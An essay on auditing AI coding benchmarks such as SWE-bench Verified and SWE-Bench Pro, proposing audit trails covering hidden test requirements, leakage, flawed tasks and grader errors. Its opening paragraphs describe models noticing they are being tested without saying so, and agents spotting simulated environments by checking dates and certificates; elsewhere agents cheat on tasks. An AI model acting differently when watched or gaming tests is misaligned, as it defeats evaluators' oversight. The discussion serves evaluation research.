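A model may know it is being tested without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but treats that rate as a lower bound on how often they were aware of it. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some kinds of misbehaviour more likely. METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of testing might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

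People may misjudge what will look real to a model. TRACE's engineers gave its sessions an average of 2.96 out of 3 for realism, but they were reading finished transcripts. An agent inside an environment can check dates, certificates and file histories, and Anthropic suspects that messages written by a model can reveal a simulation. Experienced developers could write those messages and add the half-finished branches and stale notes that real projects accumulate. Evaluators could then show pieces of the environment to fresh copies of the model, as Anthropic did. If the copies judged far fewer than 79% of the pieces to be real, the agent would probably recognize the simulation too.

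## Who checks the benchmark's makers: the proposal for audit trails

AI companies had been advertising their scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro for months before anyone published a full account of the benchmarks' flaws. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed to prevent this by requiring an audit trail for every leaderboard. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional computing society, has accepted Ganhotra's article.

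The audit trail would accompany the score wherever it appears. It would include the results of human reviews, the tests' hidden requirements, the steps the makers took to limit leaks, and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would also include a separate score for those tasks. For the bill-splitting task, readers might learn that two of three reviewers objected to the tests, that the tests require the first diner to pay the spare cent, and that a web search turns up the fix. They might also see each model's score without the task.

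Ganhotra worries about people who never see such details. An engineering director might read "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganise a team around the model. Companies also advertise scores from tests that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to these benchmarks.

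### What the disclosures would add

OpenAI's record is a good argument for publishing audit results in full. It released every reviewer's labels from its 2024 screening, and other researchers used them to measure how much the reviewers disagreed. For its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, it published totals and examples but not the labels for each task, so outsiders can't dispute particular verdicts or recalculate the scores after removing the tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

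Listing hidden requirements is practical because software can find many of them. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that checks whether tests depend on names, file paths or exact messages missing from the task description. On examples set aside for testing, 89.2% of the program's findings were right, and it found 92.9% of the hidden dependencies. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of chained tasks, 25 of 98 steps had a test that required a name or path the agent could not have inferred. Groups of tests with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. When Ding removed a single hidden name from a reference solution, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

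Leakage checks give less definite answers. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) checked 20 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified for leaks. The researchers searched the web for each task's identifier and for a distinctive ten-word passage from its prompt, then noted whether the top ten results led to the task or its solution. They treated a hit only as a lead until one of them had read the original page, and they recorded "unknown" where evidence was missing. An audit trail should keep that category, because a maker who finds no leak may not have looked in the right place.

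Even a corrected score can mislead unless the benchmark's makers say which kind of error they looked for. *TestJack* (2026) describes an automated audit of solutions that benchmarks had accepted. The audit rejected 219 of 751 accepted solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, which cut the combined score from 51.4% to 36.4%. Wang and colleagues' automated audit of agent benchmarks removed flawed tasks instead, and scores rose by 10.5 percent on average. The scores moved in opposite directions because the first audit removed undeserved passes and the second mostly removed unfair failures.

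### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that this work may leave the ranking unchanged. Ding found that SWE-Milestone's ranking held after the affected tests were removed, although scores within individual projects changed and agents that reproduced the original names lost an advantage. In that case, someone who only wants to know which model is best could reasonably ignore the problem. But nobody knows beforehand whether a ranking will hold, and Wang and colleagues found that removing flawed tasks changed some rankings.

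Another objection is that the audit may be wrong. *TestJack* rejected 7.6% of accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified, while Yu and colleagues' stronger tests had rejected about one in five. The two teams examined different sets of solutions, but such a large gap suggests that they also set different standards. Some of these disputes have no correct answer because the prompt is vague about what the solution should do. *TestJack* compared its full audit with a cheaper one and attributed the differences in their results mainly to such prompts.

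Publishing hidden requirements could also spoil some benchmarks. FrontierCode tests whether an agent can infer what a maintainer wants, and a public list of those expectations would eventually enter training data. Its makers could instead show the list to an independent reviewer and publish it once they retire the tasks.

It is also unclear whether anyone would read the audit trail. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes eight computer science researchers who all distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. Eight people can't represent a field, but company announcements suggest the same habit. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in its April 2026 launch post with a note about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic published its score for Claude Opus 4.7 with a similar footnote. A second score might have more effect than a footnote, because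 a buyer who sees 51% and 36% side by side has to ask which one to use.

### Public tasks, private tasks and a mixture

Three of the benchmarks balance secrecy and inspection differently:

| Benchmark | Tasks outsiders can read | What outsiders can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | All 731 | Every prompt and test | Models learn or look up the answers |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 24 of 100 | Prompts and graders for the 24 | The other 76 may be worse |
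| FrontierCode 2.0 | None of the 132 | Scores, through a third party with access | Unfair rules go unnoticed |

The public set of SWE-Bench Pro was repaired after several independent audits. The repair didn't cover the benchmark's other 1,134 tasks, which Scale AI keeps private. If these tasks are flawed at the rate OpenAI estimated for the public set, about 340 are broken, and nobody outside Scale can find out which ones.

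Toptal's mix of public and private tasks is a sensible compromise, but the 24 public tasks can't show that the rest are sound. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks are broken and Toptal picked the public ones at random. There would still be about a 5.5% chance that the 24 included none of the broken tasks, so ten private tasks could be broken even if all the public ones are sound. If Toptal didn't pick at random, the sample could be even less informative, since any company would like to show its best work.

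Mixing public and private tasks is also useful as the tasks age, because new models that do much better on the public ones have probably trained on them. The gap would have to exceed about 11 percentage points, since Claude Opus 5.5's scores vary so much between tasks that a smaller one could be chance. Comparing how the gap changes from one model to the next would be more sensitive, because it would cancel out any original difference in difficulty between the public and private tasks.

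Private tasks also become less private with use. When someone tests a model hosted by the company that built it, the company receives the prompt and whatever code the agent reads. The hidden tests stay secret, but the company could keep the prompt and code and have its own engineers solve the tasks. Contracts can forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that the company had complied.

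*SWE-rebench* (2025) instead uses an automated process to continually collect new public tasks, so that evaluators can test a model on problems more recent than its training data. Outsiders can read everything, but they have little time to find flaws in one batch before the next replaces it. Makers of private benchmarks could also publish their tasks, but only when they retire them. Outsiders would then learn how fair the old scores had been, which would help them judge how far to trust the new ones.

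### What Artificial Analysis can verify

The strongest outside check on FrontierCode comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the same 132 tasks with its own choice of judge. It can test whether Cognition's published scores are roughly reproducible and whether they depend on which model judges code quality. It also reports how often agents lose credit for cheating and how often safety refusals block an attempt, so readers can separate those failures from bad programming.

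Rerunning the tasks can't expose unfair grading rules, or cheating that Cognition's scanner and judge both miss. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". FrontierCode's label may only mean that outsiders have had less to examine, rather than that it is the better benchmark.

Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria in Scale AI's SWE-Atlas-QnA, another part of its index, to get more consistent verdicts, then published the dataset and the judge's settings. Besides rerunning FrontierCode's tasks, it could examine that benchmark's rules just as closely and report the results without publishing the tasks.

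Artificial Analysis's independence has practical limits too. When it compares coding tools running the same models, it uses Cognition's servers for Cognition's tool, Devin, so it depends on the company it is measuring to serve the right model with the right settings. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* also discloses that the company's founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. That is no evidence of bias, but readers of an audit trail should be able to see such connections. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that proprietary tests depend on their owners' continued goodwill, and Artificial Analysis can keep checking FrontierCode only as long as Cognition lets it.

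### Who benefits from a ranking

Cognition ranks its own model, SWE-2, on a benchmark whose tasks, rules and revisions it controls. It published the results in which SWE-2 dropped three places, which suggests it isn't deliberately favouring the model, but SWE-2 could still have a less visible advantage. Engineers who spend months learning which habits maintainers punish will naturally try to train those habits out of their own model. This may well produce a better model, but rivals couldn't learn the same lessons because the tasks are private. Cognition could reduce the problem by leaving SWE-2 out of its own table and letting Artificial Analysis publish the score.

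Firms that sell expert labour face a different conflict of interest, because a benchmark that shows models failing is good advertising for their services. Turing's *Improve Real-World Model Reasoning* advertises access to vetted engineers and names Anthropic and Google's Gemini among the AI developers the company works with. Turing also publishes SWE-bench++, a benchmark of more than 7,000 tasks for testing coding agents. Revelo's *SWE-Bench-Pro Hard* presents 20 tasks and ends by offering to sell AI developers training data, tests of unreleased models and leaderboard analysis.

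Training data sold by the same firm could also distort the ranking. Suppose the engineers who write a firm's benchmark also write training tasks for one of its customers, using the same ticket style and kind of grader. The customer's model would get practice at that firm's type of task without seeing a benchmark question, so a search for copied tasks would find nothing. An audit trail could deal with this by naming the model developers that have bought training tasks from the benchmark's makers and saying whether the same people wrote both.

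### The accusation against OpenAI

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, critics accused it of acting out of self-interest. June Kim's *Independent audits of AI benchmarks with receipts anyone can re run* (2026), a funding proposal from July, makes the charge most clearly. Kim writes that OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, when its models led, and rejected it in July, when Anthropic's Claude Fable was ahead. Kim also objects that nobody can reconstruct OpenAI's figures from what it published. Kim was seeking up to $75,000 to audit benchmarks and so stood to benefit from distrust of companies' own audits, but the objection about the figures is correct.

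Others named a different rival. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a reposted Chinese commentary, reports complaints that OpenAI acted just after Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5. The timing in both versions is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show why OpenAI acted.

The evidence that the benchmark was flawed is much stronger. OpenAI described its method and had five engineers review each flagged task. Kim's own audit, which others can rerun, found at least 15.0% of the tasks defective, and the estimates by Aggarwal and Hu were higher than OpenAI's. Scale AI then repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. Not all of those were broken, but Scale had good reason to leave sound tasks alone.

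Claude Opus 5 still beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired benchmark. Both models are newer than the ones people were arguing about in July, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have ranked on sound tasks. If OpenAI published its labels, anyone could check this by removing the 249 tasks its engineers called broken and comparing the companies' models on the other 482. The labels would also help reveal any bias in how OpenAI selected tasks for review. Its filter examined models' failed attempts, and if most of those came from OpenAI's own models, the list of broken tasks may include too many that those models failed.

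A self-interested audit can still be accurate. The greater danger is that companies will audit the benchmarks they are losing and ignore equally flawed ones they are winning. The benchmarks that stayed in favour would then be those that made the companies with the most resources for audits look good. Independent auditors could choose benchmarks by how widely people use them, as Kim proposes to do. Kim asked for about $10,000 for ten audits, and says that the audit institute AVERI charges at least $300,000 for one engagement. The two may offer very different services, but checks that others can rerun need not be expensive.

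### Keeping a benchmark honest after release

A benchmark needs maintenance even if nobody changes its tasks. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues recorded in SWE-Bench Pro's public log that they had removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. A correct solution could have passed such a test in December and failed it in January. The log is good practice, but readers can't tell which set of tests produced a score labelled only "SWE-Bench Pro".

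Version numbers would fix this if makers attached them to every score, along with the grader's version and the number of tasks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found no structured release tag or grader version in the original SWE-bench paper. Later users also ran different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on the missing 23. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (September 2026) complained that companies still publish coding scores with very little information about the set-up.

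Errors in the grading software can be larger than that. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two carefully maintained leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, using only their public records. A general-purpose agent appeared to trail a specialised one by 13 points on some airline customer-service tasks. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so about half of its attempts counted as failures without being graded. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. In another case, new grading software misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without showing an error.

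Liu recommends that leaderboards report what share of attempts they graded, keep the grader's version fixed, and publish every result that changes when they regrade old runs. Artificial Analysis follows part of this advice. When Terminal-Bench corrected its graders in November, Artificial Analysis regraded the saved outputs and explained that an attempt keeps its old score if the new grader can't handle it, or if the score changed only because of random variation in grading. Saving the outputs made this much cheaper than running the agents again.

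Outsiders also need a way to appeal. HAL's maintainers confirmed three of the errors Liu reported within five weeks, and Kim offers benchmark makers a right of reply and submits corrections to the projects. When a task is private, the company appealing can't see the grader, so someone other than the task's author should decide the appeal. An independent maintainer could have decided whether the LOG_WARNING blocker was fair. But companies will appeal only when their models fail, so appeals alone would push scores up. Reviewers should also check a random sample of passing solutions, since nobody has a reason to appeal those.

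Independent reruns check the scores companies report, but the results quickly become outdated. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run by the benchmark's maintainers because the results didn't come from the companies themselves, though he noted that the maintainers rarely update the leaderboard. Scale's leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro was also out of date. Morph found that by mid-September it had no entry for ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, so buyers had to rely on the developers' own figures or do without scores.

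Makers should also announce in advance what would lead them to retire a benchmark. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed 254 public submissions to SWE-bench and concluded that the leaderboard could no longer rank its top entries. It compares entries task by task, using pass-or-fail records that public leaderboards already publish, and puts those it can't tell apart in the same tier. One possible rule is to retire a benchmark once its top five entries share a tier. Another is to retire it when the known broken tasks could account for most of the best model's remaining failures, as had happened with SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. If OpenAI had published such a rule when it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, people could have checked whether the benchmark met it, regardless of which company was leading in July.
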